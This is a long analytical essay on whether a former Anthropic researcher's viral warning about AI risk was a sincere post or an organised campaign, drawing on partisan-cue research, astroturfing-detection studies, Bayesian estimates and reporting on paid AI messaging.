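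The messenger may have affected public opinion on climate change. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) found that Republicans became more sceptical of climate change after news coverage featured more Democratic politicians discussing it. Messages from Republican politicians who doubted climate change were less common in the news and explained less of the shift.

In a simple model of how cues could combine, the two parties are equally large, and each politician moves their own party's concern about AI by 4 points in the direction they want and the other party's by 2 points in the opposite direction. These effects add up, as the effects of arguments and cues did in Tappin's experiment.

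| Who speaks | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders warns | +4 | −2 | +1 | 6 |
| Sanders and Cruz warn | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Sanders and Cruz warn, Trump dismisses it | +4 | −2 | +1 | 6 |

In this model, Cruz's support doubles the average effect and closes the gap between the parties. Trump then cancels Cruz's effect exactly, leaving the same result as if only Sanders had spoken. Republicans probably pay more attention to the president than to a senator, so the actual gap could be wider. The model's numbers are invented, and Nicholson's results suggest that a politician's effect on the other party may be larger than the effect on their own.

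Some evidence supports the bipartisan pattern. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill, presumably the one by Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar, which was under way before the post. In the week after the post, Democrats were only 9 points more likely than Republicans to see at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Majorities in both parties already thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

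Other evidence fits the one-sided pattern better. When YouGov asked a few days later whether the risks of AI were "very serious", the gap was 24 points. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but by May 2026 Democrats' views had become much more negative and Republicans' had improved. That split came before Coxon's post, so the politicians who responded to him can't have caused it. It could be a response to Trump's enthusiasm for the industry, though Democrats may also have had other reasons.

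The parties may find it easier to agree on the danger than on what to do about it. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and studied how several states passed early AI laws. Legislators could cooperate at first partly because neither party had an established position on AI. Cooperation became harder as AI got tied to existing partisan disputes and as bills became stricter. Neither party has a traditional position on whether AI will cause human extinction, but they have disagreed for decades about how much the government should regulate business. The essayist Leicht (*Seductive Salience*) argues that the politics of AI "will be about politics, not AI", and questions whether getting Sanders to talk about AI safety should count as a win.

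So far, the evidence suggests that people in both parties hold fairly similar beliefs about the danger but differ more over how seriously to take it. None of these polls shows that the politicians caused either pattern. If they caused the gap, it should be widest among people who follow politics closely, because others are less likely to know what Cruz or Trump said. Pollsters could check by asking people whether they had heard either man's remarks.

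## Was the Coxon post organised, and how could anyone tell?

Parts of the launch were organised. Jacob Coxon gave a newspaper his story before he posted, and he gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post. According to the news site Pirate Wires, a communications firm was working with him by the next day. His critics make at least five separate claims: that he didn't believe what he wrote, that he belonged to a movement before he worked at the labs, that allies arranged the promotion in advance, that professionals helped afterwards, and that paid or fake accounts inflated the numbers. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, someone can hire a publicist and still believe what he writes.

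Coordination is any arrangement among people to post or promote something together, whether open or hidden, paid or unpaid. A charity that asks its supporters to share a video is coordinating them. Astroturfing is an organised campaign disguised as the independent views of ordinary people, such as when a company pays strangers to pose as happy customers. The serious accusation against Coxon is that he hid an arrangement, and showing that he had help wouldn't prove it.

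### Whether he meant it

The Daily Wire, a conservative site, called the resignation "an op". It suggested that Anthropic was losing ground to OpenAI and had used Coxon to frighten the government into rules that would cripple its competitors. It said he "clearly arrived at Anthropic with the idea of quitting in mind". Its evidence was that he was a junior employee who left within months, that he may still profit from his OpenAI shares, and that the company had a motive. It cited no payment, message or witness. The post also counts against this theory, because Coxon accused Anthropic by name and raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models. A company about to sell shares to the public could have arranged a less harmful warning.

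Other critics tried to show that Coxon had hardly worked at Anthropic. Townhall (2026) repeats a claim by the writer Jordan Schachtel that he spent less than two months there, based on a photograph of him at a conference on 8 July. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* says he joined in May. His start date affects how much he could have learned there, but it is weak evidence of whether he was sincere, since a plant and a disillusioned recruit might both leave early.

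Coxon says he took his concerns to his bosses at Anthropic and considered moving to a safety role, according to Mint. He decided against the move because even that "felt like being complicit in the race". If this is true, he probably didn't join the company planning to quit. So far there is only his word for it, but his former managers would know whether the conversations took place.

Coxon also told the Washington Post that he was a real person and that the beliefs were his own. A commenter on Althouse, law professor Ann Althouse's blog, responded to a post about the article by rightly asking why his sincerity should matter, since people who run a coordinated campaign may believe in it. Proof of a campaign likewise wouldn't show that Coxon was lying about his fears. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026), one of Coxon's harshest critics, accuses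 his allies of manipulating the media but still writes that Coxon's belief in doom "seems heartfelt".

### Ties to a movement

Goertzel mainly objects to the story of a programmer who suddenly became frightened by his own work. According to Goertzel, Coxon already believed that AI could end in disaster when he entered the industry, and later went public at a time he chose, with the support of effective altruists. Effective altruism is a philosophy and movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, and preventing AI disasters is one of its main causes.

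Ben Goertzel has his own interest in this argument, because the slowdown Coxon wants could obstruct his projects. He helped popularise the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do whatever a person can. Info-Tech Research Group's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over* lists SingularityNET and TrueAGI among the organisations he leads. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate with Shapira, he argued for speeding up the technology and decentralising it.

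But Coxon does have ties to people concerned about AI risk. In 2022, the year before he joined OpenAI, the Good Ventures Foundation gave him $20,159 under a "long term future" scholarship programme. Good Ventures is one of the philanthropic organisations of Dustin Moskovitz, an AI safety donor and early Anthropic investor. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* says Coxon spent part of his young adulthood among the London "rationalists", a community that overlaps with effective altruism and has discussed the dangers of AI for years. It also says that he was not a major figure among AI safety advocates, and that his friends hadn't thought him especially likely to quit for ethical reasons.

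The Daily Wire also calls him a former political operative. Brian Chau, who has led a group that opposes AI regulation, had found Coxon's photograph on the website of Newspeak, a British organisation that he says specialises in influence campaigns. He presumably means Newspeak House, a London residence and meeting place for people interested in politics and technology. The photograph shows that Coxon had some connection with it, but many people spend time at such places without running a campaign for anyone.

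A scholarship paid four years earlier is poor evidence that anyone paid for the post. It is better evidence that Coxon already took the danger seriously. That makes his warning weaker evidence that he saw something frightening inside the lab, because he may have arrived with the same belief. According to Mint, Coxon says his worry grew as the models improved faster than he had expected. He may have started out mildly concerned and become alarmed, in which case both he and Goertzel are partly right.

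### What people arranged beforehand

The best-known argument that the launch was planned came from Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank that investigates the funding of left-leaning causes. On 9 September, Thayer wrote on X that the post looked like the start of "a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to win support for Democrats who want to regulate AI. PJ Media (2026), a conservative site, quotes most of his thread and agrees.

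Thayer began with the Wall Street Journal's exclusive, which came out shortly before the post. The exclusive shows that Coxon planned his announcement, but the timing doesn't show that anyone else was directing him, because someone with hardly any followers has a particularly good reason to go to a newspaper first.

Thayer's other main evidence was who quoted the post first. The first three accounts belonged to Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, Peter Wildeford, who leads the AI Policy Network's work on policy, and Nathan Calvin, the top lawyer at Encode AI. They had all quoted it within 15 minutes, two of them within ten. Their organisations all want stricter rules for AI. Thayer got the names from Grok, X's built-in chatbot, which can make mistakes, but the order would be easy to check because each quotation shows the time it was posted. Townhall later wrote that the three had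 "hit 'repost'", but reposting is different from quoting, and nobody seems to have published a list of the first plain reposts.

Thayer then looked at the three organisations' funding. According to the passage The Daily Wire reproduces, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had advised Jaan Tallinn, another donor who invested early in Anthropic, on grants to all three or their affiliates. The AI Futures Project had received more than $2.5 million since 2024, Encode AI $516,000 in 2025, and the AI Policy Network's sister organisation $2 million. Max Nadeau, who works on technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving, which Moskovitz funds, had the fourteenth account to quote the post, 27 minutes after it appeared. Thayer noted that Nadeau hadn't posted since before Labor Day.

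"What are the odds", Thayer asked, that the first three would share a donor? The odds would be tiny if the first three were random users of X. If one user in a hundred worked for a group with Tallinn's money, the chance that all three did would be one in a million. But the people who quote a post about AI risk within minutes are mostly people who follow AI risk for a living, and few donors fund that work. Suppose that 40 people were likely to be that quick, and that 30 of them worked for groups with money from Tallinn. The chance that the first three all came from those 30 is then

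30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 ≈ 0.41

These numbers are invented, but they show that the apparent coincidence may not be surprising. We would also need to know who the ten people before Nadeau were to judge whether his appearance in fourteenth place means anything. If most of them had nothing to do with AI safety, Thayer选 picked out the person who fitted.

At least one of the three had advance notice, though not necessarily of the exact timing. Mint reports that Coxon met Kokotajlo, a former colleague at OpenAI, before leaving Anthropic, and that Kokotajlo told him quitting was the right decision. According to Hindustan Times, Coxon says he decided alone and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who quickly amplified what he said. Thayer was therefore right to suspect that some early promoters were connected to Coxon, but he had no evidence that a donor knew about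 the post, let alone ordered it.

Thayer also found it suspicious that Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill on superintelligence ready at that moment. But politicians were making proposals about AI all year. If a prominent one came out every 30 days, half of all dates would fall within a week of a proposal.

### The group chat

The Post, as quoted by Althouse, paraphrased Coxon as saying that he "didn't work with any organizations to promote his announcement before posting it on X". Althouse thought this wording left several loopholes, since he could have worked with individuals, for example, or with organisations after the post went up. The Post also wrote that people on the right had accused him of being a plant "with little evidence", and Althouse pointed out that this phrase implies there was some evidence.

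Coxon acknowledged to the Post that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help amplify his post, according to RedState, a conservative site that finds his denials unconvincing. RedState says he "framed that as something that happened after the fact". This is a hostile summary of another outlet's interview, and it doesn't include the time of the first message, the names of the ten people or what Coxon asked them to do.

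It matters when the chat began. If it began the day before the post, Coxon had arranged promotion with individuals in advance, which his statement about organisations doesn't exclude. If it began a minute after the post, it could still account for the first quotations, but it wouldn't show that he had arranged them in advance. Either way, it is coordination in the ordinary sense. It would be astroturfing only if the members had hidden their connection with Coxon to look like strangers, and the three people Thayer named posted under their own names, with their employers on public record. Readers might still have liked to know that some of the early enthusiasm came from people Coxon had asked for help.

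The chat also can't have directly caused more than a small part of the spread, since ten people are a tiny fraction of the roughly 131,000 who reposted in the early count. They could have had more influence if they had large followings and shared the post early, but that would be equally true if they had found it on their own.

### The firm DEY.

On 24 September, Pirate Wires reported that DEY. Ideas + Influence, a communications firm with clients in AI safety, had been working with Coxon as his warning spread. The story relied on two people who knew about the arrangement and an email from 9 September, the day after the post, in which the firm tried to book Coxon for an interview. Pirate Wires covers technology and politics from Silicon Valley, and its founder, Mike Solana, has also worked for Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

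Asianet Newsable, which summarises the report without taking sides, says that DEY. has worked for Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that AI will kill everyone, and advised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. Another client was Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher and one of the best-known critics of talk about extinction. RedState also lists the Ford Foundation and the Gates Foundation as clients. So DEY. has close connections with people who warn of extinction, but it also works for many others.

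The report attracted attention because of an answer Coxon had given on Fox News on 9 September. The presenter Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with "any third parties as far as this whistleblowing and coming out", and Coxon replied, "Not at all." RedState argues that the question covered the whole public rollout, so Coxon's answer could not have been truthful, because a firm was arranging interviews for him that same day.

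That is a natural way to hear the question, but "coming out" may refer only to the decision to resign and say why, and help with interviews afterwards wouldn't contradict a denial about that. Coxon's narrower statement to the Post was about organisations before the post went up, so it is consistent with an email sent the next day. But he had asked people in the AI safety community for advice before he went public, and many viewers would have wanted to know that, so his answer was at best incomplete. The published evidence doesn't establish how he understood the question or whether the firm had already begun working with him when he answered it, and calling his answer a lie would require knowing both.

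*Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*, a Free Republic forum post by SmokingJoe (2026), reproduces the message Pirate Wires used to announce its story on X. In that message, a single source with direct knowledge says that DEY. had "preemptively" booked Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. If the source is right, the firm probably knew in advance roughly when Coxon would go public.

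The firm could have learned this from Coxon, from someone he had consulted, or from a journalist, since reporters often ask outside experts for comment before they publish an exclusive. Coxon would have been in touch with the firm beforehand only in the first case, and even then we wouldn't know whether it had advised him or just received a tip. A message between them from before 8 September, or a dated contract, would be much more informative than the email from the 9th.

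DEY. doesn't publicly list Coxon as a client, and we don't know whether he paid the firm, someone else did, or it worked for free. Neither Coxon nor DEY. answered Pirate Wires' questions, and neither seems to have replied publicly since.

Help with interviews the day after the post is weak evidence by itself that the post was organised. Coxon had almost no public profile and told Hindustan Times that the response surprised him. Within a day or so he was on Fox News and CNN, and many people in that position would accept help from someone who knows how to deal with producers. Pirate Wires' argument for reporting the help is still reasonable. Coxon's warning was affecting decisions about regulation, and the public has an interest in knowing who helps to spread such warnings, whether or not the helpers are right. As Asianet Newsable notes, Pirate Wires' report doesn't establish that Coxon made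 up his warnings.

### Paid and fake accounts

The claim that money or software produced the numbers has the least evidence. Critics point out that Coxon's account had been almost dormant and then gained more than 100,000 followers within hours. The Daily Wire reports that Elon Musk said this had never happened before with a new account that had so little previous activity. It doesn't report him saying that the accounts following Coxon were fake. As the owner of X and the head of a rival AI company, he would have had the means and a motive to expose a fraud.

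Feed ranking can make an unknown account famous quickly, so fast growth could come from real users or fake ones. Some of the accusations rest on exaggerated numbers. One commenter on Althouse wrote that every elected Democrat had shared the post within an hour. Congress has more than 200 Democrats, but the Daily Wire, which has no reason to play down Democrats' involvement, cites a count of two governors, seven senators and 13 representatives who responded with calls for regulation, three of them Republicans.

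AI safety groups pay for publicity, which makes the suspicion more plausible. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to produce AI safety content since starting a "digital media accelerator" the year before. In its online application form, the institute says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. But the programme is open, and none of Coxon's accusers has produced evidence that anyone was paid to share his post.

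### How researchers detect coordination

Researchers can rarely check their methods for detecting organised campaigns against independent evidence of who took part. Such evidence exists for South Korea's 2012 presidential election, when the National Intelligence Service ran a hidden Twitter campaign in which agents posed as ordinary citizens. A list of their accounts later came out in court, and Franziska Keller, David Schoch, Sebastian Stier and JungHwan Yang used it in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (2020) to find out how those accounts differed from genuine ones.

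The best clues came from what the accounts did together rather than from anything about a single account. The researchers explain this with the relationship between an employer and its staff. Staff who receive orders at the same time tend to act at the same time. They also have little personal enthusiasm for the cause and no reason to write new messages when they can copy one. So the researchers looked for pairs of accounts that posted identical text or retweeted the same message at almost the same moment, and linked those pairs in a network. They then used the pattern to find further suspects who weren't on the court's list.

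In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (2022), the same four researchers applied this approach to all the campaigns in a large database that Twitter had published. On average, 74% of the accounts in a campaign had posted or retweeted the same thing as another account within a short time. Such behaviour was negligible in the comparison group of ordinary users.

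The method therefore misses about a quarter of the accounts in a typical campaign. It might miss more in a careful one, because the database contains only campaigns that Twitter had caught, and Twitter may have caught some of them because of this kind of clumsiness. The method can also flag genuine accounts, and even a low error rate produces many false accusations when the crowd is large. Suppose it wrongly flags one genuine account in a thousand, and a researcher runs it on 131,000 accounts that reposted Coxon. If all of them are genuine, it still flags 131 people, and a critic could publish their names as a ring. If 500 are fake, it catches 370 of those and also flags about 130 genuine users, so roughly a quarter of the flagged accounts are genuine.

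Timing is also a poor sign of coordination when a single post is spreading fast. If Coxon's post gained 12,000 reposts in its busiest hour, it averaged 200 a minute, so people who reposted it then typically did so within a minute of hundreds of strangers.

Two accounts reposting within a minute of each other becomes a more useful clue when it happens repeatedly. Suppose two strangers both repost the same 100 popular posts, each at a random time in the 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) after a post appears. The chance that they repost any given one within a minute of each other is about 2 in 1,000, so we would expect 0.2 such coincidences across the 100 posts. Ten would be practically impossible by chance, and would show that the two accounts have some connection, but not what kind.

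By these standards, the early quotations of Coxon's post are weak evidence of coordination. They were spread over a quarter of an hour, and PJ Media doesn't report that any of them used the same words. One post also can't show whether the same accounts repeatedly acted together. To check that, a researcher would have to go through months of posts from the accounts that shared Coxon's thread. This could reveal a network of fake accounts if there was one, but not a phone call to a reporter, a group chat or a publicist.

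Newer methods use more kinds of traces. Diogo Pacheco and colleagues (2021) described a general way to link accounts through any unusual behaviour they share, such as posting the same images, sequences of hashtags or links. Luca Luceri and colleagues (2024) combined several such networks into one and looked for the accounts at its centre, since an account that hides one trace may leave another. They compared the meaning of posts as well as the exact wording. This has become more important because a campaign can now easily avoid the copied text that used to give away lazy agents, by having a language model rewrite one message in a thousand ways.

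### Why friends and allies look the same

People who share a cause behave in many of the ways these methods look for, even when nobody instructs or pays them. They follow each other, get notifications when a friend posts, read the same newsletters and use the same phrases. If a colleague tells them he is going to resign on Tuesday, they will be checking their phones that day.

Luis Vargas, Patrick Emami and Patrick Traynor (2020) trained software to distinguish the daily activity of known disinformation campaigns on Twitter from that of legitimate communities, such as politicians. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of campaigns it finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The software scored 0.98 on later activity by campaigns in its training data, but 0.71 on activity unlike that data, mainly because it wrongly flagged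 more legitimate users. Using such software on the AI safety community would resemble the second test, because that community was not in the training data.

Leonardo Nizzoli and colleagues (2021) measured coordination as a matter of degree among users discussing the 2019 British general election. They found several groups, including campaigners for tactical voting, who wanted others to see their messages and had little reason to hide that they were working together. A high score on such a measure shows that people acted together, but someone still has to find out whether they hid it, whether they were paid and whether the accounts belonged to real people.

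The common donor is evidence of the same kind. Tallinn funds groups that worry about AI, and such groups shared Coxon's post. We would expect this overlap whether or not Tallinn arranged the promotion.

### What early reposts are worth

Early reposts by allies should raise suspicion of a secret campaign by an amount that depends on how common such campaigns are and how often allies repost early without one. Suppose 1% of viral posts come from secret campaigns, in which someone arranged the promotion in advance and hid it. Suppose also that allies are among the first to repost in 95% of those cases and in 60% of all others.

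Among 10,000 viral posts, 100 are then secret campaigns, and 95 of those have early reposts by allies. Of the other 9,900, 5,940 have them too. So if we see early reposts by allies, the probability of a secret campaign is

95 / (95 + 5,940) ≈ 1.6%

The reposts raise the probability that the Coxon post was organised only from 1% to 1.6%. They look suspicious because nearly every organised campaign has similar reposts, but most other viral posts have them too.

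The result depends heavily on the 60% figure. If allies were the first to share only 10% of ordinary viral posts, the probability would rise to about 9%. Researchers could estimate the real figure by collecting viral posts from people in other small professions, such as doctors who resign over hospital safety, and checking who shared them first. For a post about AI risk by someone with friends in AI safety, 60% may well be too low.

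The conclusion also depends on the starting figure, as it does when people judge Coxon's sincerity from his resignation. The table shows results for someone who starts at 1% and for someone who starts at 20% because they think one in five viral political posts is a secret campaign. It compares the early reposts with two other kinds of evidence, again using invented numbers.

| Evidence | Share of secret campaigns with it | Share of other viral posts with it | Probability, starting from 1% | Probability, starting from 20% |
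|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies among the first to repost | 95% | 60% | 1.6% | 28% |
| A communications firm books interviews the next day | 80% | 20% | 3.9% | 50% |
| Messages from before the post that plan hidden promotion | 50% | 0.5% | 50% | 96% |

Half of all secret campaigns in this example leave no such messages to find, but the messages are still by far the best evidence in the table because they hardly ever turn up without a campaign. The 0.5% allows for forgeries and misunderstandings.

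The effects of the first two rows can be multiplied only if the two kinds of evidence are independent, and doing so would take the probability from 1% to 6%. In Coxon's case they probably weren't independent, since the people likely to share his post early were also likely to know a firm that works for the AI safety movement. One set of friendships could account for both, and the true figure would then be below 6%.

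## How do audiences decide whether a warning is sincere or engineered?

Probably few people who saw Jacob Coxon's post knew who had shared it first or whether a communications firm was helping him. The rest had to judge his sincerity from what they could see and from their persuasion knowledge, meaning what they knew about how others try to influence them.

### From noticing a tactic to discounting a message

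*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) is the standard account of how people use their knowledge of persuasion. Its subject is shoppers and advertisers, but the same steps apply to a reader and a warning. The reader notices something that could be a tactic, works out what the speaker might want, and decides how to respond. Often the reader gives the message less weight, thinks less of the speaker, or both.

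Suppose a woman sees five strangers on X call the same resignation "a wake-up call" within an hour. She thinks nothing of the phrase at first, but by the fifth post she suspects that someone is organising them, and she sees the first four differently too. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning. Her response then depends largely on which motive occurs to her. She may ignore all five posts if she decides that a campaign group wants a new law, but she may overlook the repetition if she decides that the writers are friends who read the same newsletter.

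People learn about persuasion tactics from experience, friends and news about advertising, so their beliefs about these tactics differ and can be wrong. Someone who believes that genuine whistleblowers never hire publicists will misjudge a sincere one who does. Recognising a tactic doesn't always make people more sceptical, and it can make a speaker more credible if people associate the tactic with honesty, as they might with citing an independent test.

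Noticing a tactic also takes attention. Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that people's judgments of salespeople depend on how easily an ulterior motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity people have to spare. When the motive was obvious, busy customers used their persuasion knowledge as readily as people who were only watching. When it was less obvious, busy customers used it less than the observers did, according to the online textbook chapter *Persuasion and attitude change*.

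Someone scrolling through X is probably more like the busy customer. When the head of an AI company warns about AI, a commercial motive comes to mind at once, so even an inattentive reader may be suspicious. An unknown researcher who has just quit his job has no such obvious motive, and most readers would probably believe him at first. An accusation that the warning was staged gives them a motive to suspect, even if the accusation is false, because busy readers seldom have time to check it.

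### How well people recognise bots and AI-written posts

People are poor at judging whether AI helped to write a post. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two AI models rewrite six real posts from before 2020. Each of 214 participants rated one original and three rewritten posts without knowing that AI was involved, and later judged whether a human had written each one unaided. They were right 49% of the time, which is about chance level. When unsure, they tended to assume that the author was human.

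In a study of LinkedIn posts on subjects such as marketing, rewriting by AI did not measurably change how trustworthy the posts seemed on average, but the instructions given to the AI mattered. The most detailed instructions told it to add an idea that wasn't in the original. Readers found the resulting posts more trustworthy, although the AI had made up the new material and nobody had checked it. Readers may be more careful with a claim that everyone could die, but the study suggests that a polished style is poor evidence of whether to trust a warning's author.

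Suspicion of AI can also fall on people who haven't used it. Joos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which readers saw Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, and trusted hosts less if their profiles were labeled as written with an AI assistant. A later, larger experiment on news-like content found no significant effect of such labels, so it isn't clear how much damage the suspicion does.

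People do little better with bots, which are accounts run wholly or partly by software. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked Americans what share of social media accounts were bots, before and after they tried to tell bots from people in 20 Twitter profiles. The average guess beforehand was 32%. Twitter had put spam and false accounts at 5%, and a 2017 scholarly estimate put automated accounts at 9–15%. After the task, the average guess rose to 38%, although nobody had told the participants how many of the profiles were bots. The study had no control group, so some of the rise could come from answering the same question twice.

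Overestimating the number of bots makes a weak hunch seem stronger than it is. Suppose a reader suspects 60% of bots, but also 40% of real people, of being bots. If 10% of accounts are bots, an account he suspects has a 14% chance of being one. If he believes that 32% are, he will put the chance at 41%.

In the same experiments, people's confidence in their ability to spot bots explained only about 1% of the variation in how well they did. They also rated bots' influence on other people at 3.1 out of 5, but on themselves at only 2.0. A reader with this bias may conclude that a popular warning has fooled other people but not him.

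Judgements improve when several people make them independently. In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026) studied the records of Botometer, a free website that estimates how likely a Twitter account is to be a bot. After he removed bulk searches by researchers and software, the records contained about 1.2 million checks of 835,000 accounts between September 2020 and June 2023. People had checked 85% of these accounts only once. Accounts that drew suspicion repeatedly had higher bot scores, and Twitter was more likely to suspend them.

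This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the scores come from Botometer's own software and Twitter suspended accounts for many reasons besides automation. The agreement is also informative only if people became suspicious independently, not because they had all read the same accusation.

The records also give some idea of what makes people suspicious. The accounts people checked were older than Twitter accounts in general, with a median age of almost four years compared with two, and had about four times as many followers. Names ending in a long string of digits, which many people take as a sign of a bot, were hardly more common among checked accounts (9.6%) than among others (8.8%). But the checked accounts were unusually active on the day of the check, so people were probably reacting to something the account had just posted. Critics who suspected Coxon's account because it had been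 nearly dormant were therefore using a less common clue.

### People suspect their opponents

People who dislike what an account posts have a reason to call it a bot, since nobody has to answer a bot's arguments. In *Disagree?* (2021), Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues tested whether politics distorts these judgements by asking 151 people to decide which of 24 Twitter accounts were human. The researchers expected people to see ambiguous accounts as bots when they disagreed with them, but only a subgroup who knew more about the subject did so.

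The university's press release, *Don't Agree?* (Vierjahn, 2021), presents the effect as more general. It covers three surveys with about 600 participants in total and reports that supporters of each party tended to suspect the other party's content. It adds that participants mostly used bot-detection software to confirm what they already thought. Visitors to Botometer may have done the same in many of its million checks.

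The bias may have been stronger among people who knew more because experienced users call accounts bots to insult people they disagree with, without necessarily believing that software runs the accounts. *You are a Bot!* (2023) discusses this explanation. According to Elmas, that study of public bot accusations on Twitter found that people increasingly used them to discredit and dehumanise others in political arguments. Someone who replies "nice psyop" to a warning about AI may likewise mean only that he dislikes it, so counting such replies would overstate how many people think the warning is staged.

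Other experiments have found a partisan bias that goes beyond insults. In 2021, Harry Yan and colleagues reported that Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for people, while Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative people for bots. For *Not our kind of crowd!* (2025), Lüders, Reiss and colleagues surveyed 452 Twitter users, who tended to associate the dangers of bots with their political opponents. In an experiment with another 619 people, partisan leanings explained systematic errors in telling bots from humans.

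If the same is true of warnings about AI, a Republican who sees Bernie Sanders share one will be quicker than a Democrat to suspect a campaign, and a Democrat will be quicker to suspect that an influencer who praises the AI industry is paid to do it. Either may be right in a particular case, but how strongly they suspect it mostly reflects their politics.

### Fake crowds can persuade people who expect them

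Astroturfing is meant to make an opinion look popular. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, tested whether it also changes what readers think. They showed 2,353 people comments on three issues, written to imitate a pro-Russian campaign. The comments shifted readers' opinions and made readers less certain.

The researchers also tried to protect some participants by warning them beforehand. Psychologists call this inoculation, after the idea that a weak dose of a false argument helps people resist a stronger one. Only one of the three kinds of warning worked, and only for a short time. It rebutted the same arguments that participants were about to read. Knowing in general that fake comments exist was apparently not enough.

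A companion study, *Forged Examples as Disinformation* (Zerback and Töpfl, 2021), found that a few fake comments were enough to bias readers' impression of what other people believed. Again, only the specific rebuttal helped, and its effect was brief.

The persuasion knowledge model offers a plausible explanation. A general warning tells people that a tactic exists, but they still have to recognise it in a particular comment, which they can't do if the imitation is good. A rebuttal works even if they never suspect the commenter, because they already know what is wrong with the argument. Answering the claims in fake comments that praise or ridicule a warning about AI would therefore probably work better than telling people to beware of bots.

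### Who pays for messages about AI

Readers are right to think that some of what they see about AI is paid for, because both AI safety groups and the industry's allies pay people to post.

On the safety side, the Future of Life Institute's accelerator has 30 projects. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes another programme, the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week course in Berkeley for experienced creators, including one who used to make videos about romance novels. During the fellowship, 60% of their posts had to be about AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work as well as catastrophe.

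ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on the danger of superintelligence, pays established channels to make videos. The videos on its own YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the popular science show *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, says it is trying to close an "awareness gap" between the public and people who follow AI.

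The largest known effort on the industry's side is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must name its donors). The newsletter Obsolete, whose author is a critic of OpenAI, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the super PAC $25 million. Its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, was behind offers of $5,000 per TikTok video to influencers who would present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. The offers became public because a marketing agency made one to Taylor Lorenz, who investigates paid influencers and wrote about it for Wired in May 2026.

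OpenAI says it has given neither group any money or other support, and that Brockman acted in a personal capacity. Obsolete doubts this, partly because OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set up the super PAC, and the head of Build American AI called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter. OpenAI denied that too. Lehane says he has had no part in the super PAC's daily decisions since it began.

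Brockman's gift alone would pay for about 21 years of the accelerator's planned spending of $100,000 a month. But a super PAC spends mostly on elections, so the comparison doesn't show that the industry outspends safety groups on creators. Wealthy donors worried about AI have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade, mostly on nonprofits and grants to persuade elite institutions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

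Some of the industry's alleged tactics go beyond paying influencers. According to Obsolete, Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, of the industry watchdog the Midas Project, linked Build American AI to two X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second posted that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away and shared a picture of an assault rifle. If the link is real, the group was helping to produce extreme warnings about AI to make people who warn about it look dangerous. In another case, a contractor for Build American AI used AI "journalists" to attack critics of the industry. Leading the Future said it hadn't known about this and had ended the arrangement.

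Commercial marketers can buy attention even more cheaply. New York Magazine's *Your Feed Is the Product of a Stealth Marketing Campaign* (2026) describes "clipping", in which an agency pays people to post short video clips from ordinary-looking accounts. If a clip gets enough early views, the platform's ranking software shows it to many more people. Clients pay about $1 per thousand views, compared with $30 or more for television. At that price, the 169 million views on Coxon's post would have cost about $169,000, which several organisations interested in AI could easily afford.

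Obsolete argues that no fake campaign could produce over 100 million views in a day, because otherwise the AI industry would have a better image. This argument isn't strong, since people can see a company's message many times and still dislike the company. One clipping agency's founder told New York Magazine that a campaign costing less than $10,000 had brought nearly 100 million views. But he was advertising his own business, and his figure covered a whole campaign, not one written post on X in a day. Clips also fail if real users don't watch or share them. Money can therefore explain a large view count, but it less plausibly explains why named colleagues would risk their jobs to agree with a post.

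### What the rules require people to disclose

Sponsor labels should help audiences judge sincerity, but the American rules leave large gaps. According to New York Magazine, a 2024 Federal Trade Commission rule bans undisclosed endorsements and networks of accounts that make a product or person look more popular, with penalties of over $50,000 per violation. None of the clipping agencies the magazine interviewed had heard of anyone in their industry being investigated. The commission regulates commerce, so the rule may not cover a paid post that only argues for or against an AI law.

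International Business Times UK's *MAGA Influencers Allegedly Use Secret Group Chats Named After Trump Shooting* explains that, under election law, a political committee's payment to a consulting firm appears in Federal Election Commission records. If the firm then pays an influencer, nobody has to report it, and the influencer doesn't have to tell followers. A reader who looks up Leading the Future's filings can therefore learn that a firm received money, but not who posted what.

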